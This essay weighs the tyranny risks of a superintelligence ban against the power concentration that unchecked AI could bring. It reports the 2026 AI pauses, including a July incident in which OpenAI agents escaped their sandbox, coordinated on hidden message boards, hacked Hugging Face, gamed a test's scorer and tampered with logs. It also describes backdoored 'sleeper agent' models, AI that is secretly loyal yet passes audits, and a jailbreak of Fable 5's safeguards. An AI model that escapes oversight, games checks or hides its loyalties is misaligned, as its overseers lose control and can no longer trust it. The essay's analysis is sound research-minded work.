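| Power | Who would hold it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Approving training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | Their own governments |
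| Tightening limits in an emergency | The Director-General, for 30 days | The United States or China, by veto |
| Deciding which research to forbid | The technical body | The United States or China, by veto |
| Ordering a surprise inspection | The United States and China together | Either of them, by refusing |
| Changing the treaty's basic terms | The United States and China together | Either of them, by refusing |
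| Using force against a suspected project | Any member country | The Council, which reviews whether the force was justified |

The Director-General would have little chance of becoming a dictator. He would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council could dismiss him earlier. Either government could veto his decisions. Neither the Council nor the technical body would have an army or any authority over matters unrelated to AI, such as taxes and elections.

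The two governments would be much harder to remove. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, neither of whom Brazilian voters could replace. Together the two countries have about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. The drafters say the Council could admit more members, but leave this to negotiation.

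The voting rules also favour keeping the ban. Because the Council acts only by consensus, either government could keep the restrictions in place even if the rest of the world wanted to relax them. Members would review the treaty every three years, but it would not expire if they failed to renew it. These rules are meant to stop one government from lifting the ban too early, but they would also allow a government to keep it for selfish reasons.

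A country can leave after giving 12 months' notice. MIRI explains that during that time the other members may make sure it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and it has to cooperate. A small country might have to give up its most powerful chips, and it could not buy replacements from members afterwards. The United States and China, which already hold the vetoes, could ignore these conditions more safely. Nobody could enforce the conditions against them without risking a major war, so in practice the right to leave would be worth most to them.

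The provisions on force are the most open to abuse. MIRI says that in an emergency, or once other methods had failed, members could use targeted cyber or military attacks against a project to build superintelligence. They would have to limit the harm, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped. But under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A powerful country could therefore use a weaker country's large but harmless model as a legal excuse to attack it. The Council would review the attack, but it acts by consensus, so a member could presumably block a finding against itself.

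The same rule weakens surprise inspections. The draft treaty takes these from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. Under the draft, either the United States or China could apparently refuse an inspection of its own territory. Both would still use their spy agencies to watch each other. A government that hid a programme would have the same advantages as one with a national-security exemption.

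Companies might gain from the treaty too. A firm that already owned a very large model could keep selling access to it, while the law would stop any newcomer from training a rival. The firm would have a commercial reason to defend the ban, as the Spacing Guild does in *Dune*. Models that anyone can download would provide some competition. A government could also tax the extra profits or require the firm to let others use the model on fair terms, but the draft does not settle either matter.

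Power might become most concentrated when the ban ended. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting it, including a proven record of safety research and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If that project built the first superintelligence, the people running it would be far more powerful than any inspector had been. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also want to reduce the danger of concentrated power before lifting the ban, but do not say who should run the project.

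Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. As safeguards, they propose international controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency. They think the alternative is worse, because a race might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Most of these safeguards would depend on the member countries. An American researcher could take the enforcement agency to court, whereas in a dictatorship the agency would add to powers that no independent judge restrains. The treaty is therefore more likely to entrench existing autocracies than to turn a healthy democracy into one.

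The draft as a whole falls well short of elite control. It would give two governments lasting privileges over one technology, much as the nuclear treaty does for five. Abecassis, one of the drafters, calls the arrangement a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances between former enemies. Such alliances rarely turn into a single government. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together until 1945 and were enemies again within a few years. That history makes a joint Sino-American tyranny look unlikely, but it also suggests the ban might not last for decades.

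### Would governments go that far?

One reader replied to Barnett that even if a permanent pause required totalitarianism, campaigning for a pause would hardly make totalitarianism more likely, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett responded that about 26% of the world's people already live under closed autocracies and that states have grown larger and more powerful over the past two centuries. He also argued that if a long pause requires tyranny, and nobody will accept tyranny, then campaigning for a pause is still a mistake.

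An argument about what a permanent ban would require is different from a prediction of what would happen. The chance that a ban leads to tyranny is the chance that governments keep it after it becomes intrusive, multiplied by the chance that the intrusion then leads to tyranny. For illustration, if governments had a 10% chance of keeping the ban, and half of those cases ended in tyranny, the overall risk would be 5%. Barnett's argument is mainly about the chance that an intrusive ban, if kept, leads to tyranny.

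Voters might never face a clear choice between dropping the ban and accepting tyranny, because enforcement could expand gradually. A government could register large clusters one year, smaller ones a few years later and individual chips after that, and each measure might seem a modest response to the latest violation. A legislature could guard against this by limiting inspections in the original law and requiring a new vote to extend them to smaller machines. Dictatorships would have less reason to limit inspections, since they may welcome an excuse to inspect computers.

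Another reply is that inspectors can focus on the few companies that make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Controlling these firms requires far fewer inspectors than searching homes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected this option because it would also take away the safe uses of AI.

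Strict control of chips can therefore replace much of the surveillance of people, but at an economic cost. Belrose thought governments would resist such control because the same kinds of chips are used for computer games, business and science. A government that shuts down chip production lowers the risk of a police state but gives up more growth. If it lets chips improve instead, it keeps more of that growth but may later have to inspect smaller machines.

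Heninger doubted that a police state could sustain a ban for a thousand years more easily than ordinary regulation could. In his view, an institution lasts if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and a police state will collapse if even the elite stop believing in it. Caplan's account of the Soviet Union supports this view, since the country changed under leaders who had lost faith in the system they inherited.

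Heninger's point shows how a society might keep a ban without coercing most people, as Butler's Erewhonians did. Barnett himself thought people might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable over centuries, though he did not consider this especially likely. Such a society might stagnate, but it would not need a ruling elite to enforce the ban.

But a ban on superintelligence would need more widespread belief than an ordinary institution does. A tax system survives if most people pay, whereas one successful violator could defeat the ban. Even if nearly everyone supported it for generations, governments would need some way to find the few who did not. That could take anything from a handful of inspectors at chip factories to a camera in every home, depending mostly on how much computing power those few people needed to build superintelligence.

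## Pauses and access limits tried so far

Companies and the US government halted parts of AI work several times in 2026. These halts provide some direct evidence on whether a pause would be extended indefinitely, as Barnett worries, and on who keeps access during one.

### The pause nobody took

The best-known request for a pause failed. In an open letter published in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading company agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April that the company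 was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he didn't offer this as a concession to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail.

The pause never began, so it provides no evidence about whether a pause would be extended. Each company would have had to stop without knowing whether its rivals had stopped, and nobody would have punished companies that carried on.

### The halts of 2026

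The halts that did happen were much narrower than the one the signers wanted.

| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | All customer use of both models | 18 days until the government lifted its order |
| OpenAI, summer | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
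| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | Its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, still under way in early December |

Only the June halt came from a government. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

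On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they lived. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

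The company thought the order was unjustified. When it repeated the Amazon test, every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including much weaker ones. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. Government researchers tested the safeguards, Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

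The length of the halt depended heavily on the test Anthropic had to pass. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick. If Lutnick had insisted on one, the halt might never have ended. He accepted a fix for one known weakness, along with some promises. According to DW, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, so the government kept some power over the company after the halt ended.

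OpenAI's summer pauses followed a worse incident in July, when its AI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and began to release its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

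Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Early reports, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to other incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

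OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. Some escaped by finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving from one system to another and reaching the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

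The company announced this on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. It had set the condition for resuming, run the test and judged the result itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked this.

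On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. This latest delay did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time.

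### Why the halts stayed short

By early December, every halt in the table except the last had ended, and none had lasted more than several weeks. In the June case, officials blocked Fable 5, examined it and then let it go ahead, all in under three weeks. This goes against Hanson's view that nobody handles a change this way, though he was thinking of much bigger changes than one company's product.

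These halts don't show that Barnett is wrong, because most of them had no announced end date to overrun. Anthropic's delay is the exception. Amodei has named January, and he says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by then. Even if he does, Anthropic could resume whenever it liked, and an extension of a few weeks would be far shorter than the decades Barnett has in mind.

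The companies also had strong reasons to resume. When Fable 5 went offline, automated work stopped midway and customers rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

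Competition seems to have weakened another of Anthropic's precautions. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, so that the model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and rivals. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

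A treaty that stopped every company would remove most of this pressure. No developer would lose customers to a rival that kept going, and the officials who could end the halt would not bear its losses. The short pauses of 2026 are therefore little evidence of how long a treaty would last. If anything, they suggest that competition kept them short, which gives Barnett some reason to worry about a halt that competition would not cut short.

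A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, may provide something closer to a test. On 22 November he suggested that developers agree to keep their models below a common capability ceiling until they can monitor the models' behaviour better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that no such agreement exists and that the ceiling would be hard to measure. One measure he suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But each company tests its models on different data, and training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its score. Companies could therefore exceed such a ceiling while appearing to respect it. They might also disagree for years about whether anyone had met the conditions for raising it.

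### Who kept access

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version of Anthropic's model, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 American institutions, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the institutions included major companies and government agencies. European officials and other allies complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington.

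Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick approved the list of institutions and reserved the right to change it "at any time". The Pentagon and the National Security Agency also had to agree before Fable 5 could return to the public.

The reason for this order was sensible. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so a power company that gets it early can repair its systems before attackers have anything as good. But Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a customer's remote use of an AI model as an export. The department's own published opinions suggested that it was not one, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's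 customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On the same day, OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an order, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI promised wider access within weeks and objected to making the process permanent because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. Anthropic likewise accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear rules. At the time, the companies had to negotiate case by case with officials who could change their minds.

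Some of these limits outlasted the halt. In July, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted American organisations in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic was coordinating with the government over whom to add to the programme, including partners abroad. Its later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are again one model with two sets of safeguards. OpenAI also divided access to GPT-6 Astra, after judging that the model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full functions.

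Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. Such a pause keeps a new model from customers, but the company's own engineers may still be able to use it to write code and run experiments while everyone else waits. An Anthropic rule limits this internal use for 14 days, and the company has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. The law Amodei proposes would go further and let regulators block internal use as well as sales.

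None of this amounts to elite control. The list of approved users had more than 100 institutions with different interests, the public regained access to Fable 5 within days, and other companies' models stayed on sale throughout. Congress could take away Lutnick's powers, and voters can replace the government he serves in. But within two weeks of the June order, a privileged group that included government agencies had formed. A ban with a national-security exemption could create the same kind of group and keep it in place much longer.

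Lutnick could decide who got Mythos 5 only because Anthropic had already built it. If a ban stopped both governments and companies from building the next system, nobody could decide who got access to it, unless someone built it in secret.

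## Who would hold power without a ban

Without a ban, companies and governments will keep building stronger AI, and whoever builds a system will decide who may use it and whose orders it follows. This could help an elite hold power, because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and advanced AI could do much of that work.

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The 190 members who got in voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it. The country's Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It said parliament had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines given the same orders might have carried them out in full, which could have delayed or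 prevented the vote.

### Coups that need fewer people

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Much of this could happen openly and legally, because AI systems might be cheaper and faster than people, and a head of government normally has the right to give orders.

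Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 95% chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is only 0.6%. Real officers watch what the others do, so the true figure would be higher, but a plotter would still have to worry about every one of them. A hundred copies of one AI system would probably all respond the same way. The coup would fail if the developer had trained the system to refuse illegal orders, but no copy would refuse if the developer had trained it to obey the president whatever he said. The outcome would therefore depend on the few people who choose and check the training.

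The leader of an AI company could also train a model to behave well in every test while secretly serving him. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass security checks and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. A secretly loyal model that helps build later models could pass its loyalty on to them.

Researchers have built crude versions of such systems. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send it questions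 failed. An auditor with only an ordinary customer's access might therefore miss a secret loyalty.

A small group might also keep the strongest system for itself and use it for weapons design, cyberattacks, persuasion and planning. People planning a coup would want to give access to far fewer users than the 100 or more institutions approved for Mythos 5 in June, and they would keep the list secret.

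The danger depends on how far ahead a group with exclusive access could get. A lead of a few months, which is typical today, would not be enough to defeat an army. But if AI did most AI research, a short lead might grow until rivals could not catch up.

A head of state is better placed to try any of this than a chief executive, because he already commands the army and the police can cut off the electricity to a company's data centres. A company's leaders would probably need either secret control of military systems or a partner in government.

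### When a state no longer needs its people

Even without a coup, a government could also become hard to remove. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but perhaps more because governments and companies need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work instead, most of that pay will go to whoever owns the machines, and companies will have less reason to make what ordinary households want.

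Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that treats its people badly enough risks a revolt. AI could weaken all of these checks at once by supplying the revenue, staffing the police and predicting protests.

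Suppose, to use invented numbers, that harsh repression would halve what citizens produce. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from their work would lose 40% of its revenue by repressing them. If it got only 5% from their work and the rest from taxes on AI companies, it would lose 2.5%, which a ruler might willingly give up to get rid of the opposition.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state's, which can live on oil revenue and spend some of it keeping the elite and the army loyal. The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil and minerals had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But oil states still need people to staff their armies, courts and police, and a state with advanced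 AI might not, so the comparison may understate the danger.

One remedy would be to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They add that owning shares might not protect people for long either. Their example, taken from a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, is the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

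Without a ban, power might pass to AI systems rather than to an elite. In the milder version of this outcome, people might be richer than they are today and still vote, while AI systems drafted and applied laws that few voters or politicians understood. In the extreme version, AI-run institutions would serve nobody, not even the people nominally in charge of them.

Systems that match people at most work would be enough to make workers and officials unnecessary, so none of this requires superintelligence. Once the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill ended, companies could get licences for roughly human-level systems, and people could gradually lose power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. A ban on all advanced AI would prevent most of this.

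*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which voters might decide to interrupt if they saw their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could do this easily, because companies that profit from replacing people would spend part of the profit on shaping laws and public opinion. It also wouldn't be enough for a few countries to hold back, because the most powerful economies might then belong to the states whose people had the least power. This competition between countries is a reason to prefer a worldwide restriction to a national one, but it is also why Barnett thinks a worldwide ban would need so much force.

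### Regimes that could last for millions of years

In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of what usually ends a dictatorship, such as the founder's death, a revolt or defeat in war. They claim that AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

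A regime would begin by storing its founders' values in digital form, perhaps as an AI system trained to judge as they would. Officials could consult that system on new questions instead of arguing over an old text as people do in *Dune*. AI workers would carry out its decisions. They would not age, and the regime could regularly compare them with the stored original and reset any that had changed.

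Copies protect the original against corruption. The table assumes that each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, independently of the others, and that the regime repairs damaged copies every year to match the majority. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

| Number of copies | Chance per year that most are corrupted | Average wait until that happens |
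|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion years |

The long waits depend on the copies failing independently. If every copy had the same flaw from the beginning, or a single attacker could reach all of them, extra copies would not help.

A regime would need more than perfect storage to stay in power. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that developers have found a way to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. To last the longest, a regime would also have to be one that no outside power could defeat, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together. The paper describes what would be possible and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. A democracy could use the same methods to protect its constitution, but they might also preserve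 the constitution's mistakes.

A much smaller improvement in stability would still matter. Suppose an ordinary dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year. It then has a 13% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI lowered the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

### What a ban would keep from its enforcers

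A ban might need a strong enforcer, but an enforcer who obeyed it would have to rely on human inspectors, soldiers and officials. They could refuse orders, and their successors could lose faith in the system, as Soviet leaders did. If such a government became a tyranny, it would lack advanced AI, the tool most likely to make its rule permanent. Unrestricted development might not require an enforcer, but it would make advanced AI available to whichever government or company got furthest ahead.

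A national-security exemption would remove this advantage. Citizens of the exempt country might then be worse off than they would be without a ban, when they could at least use competing systems.

A ban would not rule out a surveillance state either. Governments can already use narrow AI to recognise faces and search private messages, and most proposals would leave such programs legal. The ban would deny them only the systems that could replace the people who run the surveillance. A tyranny might also last a long time without advanced AI. Caplan did not assume advanced AI when he estimated that a totalitarian world government might survive for a thousand years. A single world authority enforcing a ban would therefore carry some risk of lock-in, though probably less than the same authority with advanced AI.

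### Who controls AI in 2026

Spending on AI is highly concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. That is 77% more than in 2025, and more than any country except the United States spends on its armed forces. Much of it pays for data centres and AI chips.

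A few companies also own the largest data centres. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Elon Musk's AI company owns Colossus 2, and he decides how to use it, subject to the law and his investors.

These companies currently face few legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press reported that Trump described this as a way for them to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

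By other measures, AI seems to be spreading quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

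Having many users is the weakest of these checks on an elite. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will do for its users and can cut any of them off. Users could then switch to a rival, as Anthropic's customers did in June, so their power comes from having a choice of suppliers rather than from being numerous.

Open-weight models give people more independence, since no company or government can take back copies already on computers around the world. But a copy is of limited use without chips to run it. A group with a thousand times as many chips as another can run about a thousand times as many AI workers on the same model. Developers can also stop publishing their newest models. Being four months behind the leader matters little while AI improves at its present pace, but it could be decisive if the leader's AI were rapidly improving itself.

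Falling prices have a similar limit. They make last year's abilities cheap for everyone, but a plotter would want this year's, in enormous quantities.

None of the companies holds the power of a ruling elite today. They compete with one another, governments can regulate them, and people without the newest model can still vote, strike and refuse orders. The spending figures are more useful for judging who could run millions of AI workers if those workers became as capable as people.

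### AI that obeys nobody

A lasting dictatorship built on AI requires AI that does what the dictator wants. If AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it might take power for itself, and no human group would rule. No AI has done this, but in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, though no one had told them to.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. During training in May, agents had found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software, and later a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt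 it, wiping the messages, but the people in charge had not understood how important the messages were. Within days, the agents had set up a new message board.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents looked for the answers outside OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

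OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, were involved between 7 and 13 July. By METR's count, about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not run the check they were trying to get past.

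OpenAI did not trace the activity to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for days without knowing it, but much weaker evidence that AI would try to rule people. The agents were cheating on a test, and they often got in one another's way. At least one refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation*. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing, though more capable agents might be harder to stop.

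The agents' behaviour would also worry a dictator who relied on AI. OpenAI found that they did not always distrust goals from other agents. In one case, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If thousands of AI soldiers could influence one another like this, their failures would not be independent, and extra copies would give a regime less protection than the table suggests.

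A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily use people to control it while it did so. They might therefore overthrow a government and then lose power to the AI.

Progress in alignment, the research on making AI do what its developers intend, reduces the risk that AI acts against everyone, but it also makes AI more dependable for anyone plotting a coup. So the easier someone expects alignment to be, the more they should worry about coups relative to AI that nobody controls. An effective ban would prevent both dangers, at least while it lasted.

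### Audits, access and suppliers

Outside audits are a milder alternative to a ban, but they limit a company's leaders only if those leaders can't choose what the auditors see. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been exchanging messages since May.

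Soon after the break-in became public, METR called more broadly for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. It also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* went further and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigations after sufficiently serious incidents. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

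A law requiring audits would take some power from AI company leaders, but who gains from it would depend on who receives the results. If auditors reported only to the president, they might help the person best placed to misuse AI. If they also reported to the legislature and the courts, those institutions could act on the findings too.

Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look specifically for secret loyalties, and developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power. Because copies of a system tend to behave alike, a model well trained to refuse could stop a plot more reliably than a hundred officers. But someone outside the company would have to check that the model had that training and that nobody had removed it from the version the government uses.

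They also recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several independent institutions. A legislature with the same AI as the president could use it to examine his plans and find hidden orders in his software. Opening the systems to everyone would spread power further, but it would also give criminals and hostile states any ability the systems had to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Sharing them with a few hundred institutions that have different interests, including courts and opposition parties, might provide most of the protection against a coup with less of that risk. The June list included enough institutions, but it was a poor model because one cabinet secretary could change it at any time.

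Governments could also buy AI for their armed forces from several independent suppliers. If one company supplied every system, anyone who secretly made its AI loyal to themselves could control all the systems. With four suppliers, that person might control only a quarter of them, and the rest could resist. This protection would fail if all four suppliers had built on the same underlying model, or if the president could order every supplier to make its systems obey him alone.

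These policies would do less about the gradual loss of power. For that, Kulveit and colleagues discuss higher taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI ownership of assets, and laws that require people to make the most important decisions. They expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more wealth a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. For instance, a law requiring human officers to approve every arrest would keep some check on the police, but a government could save money by repealing it and would then face less resistance to its later actions.
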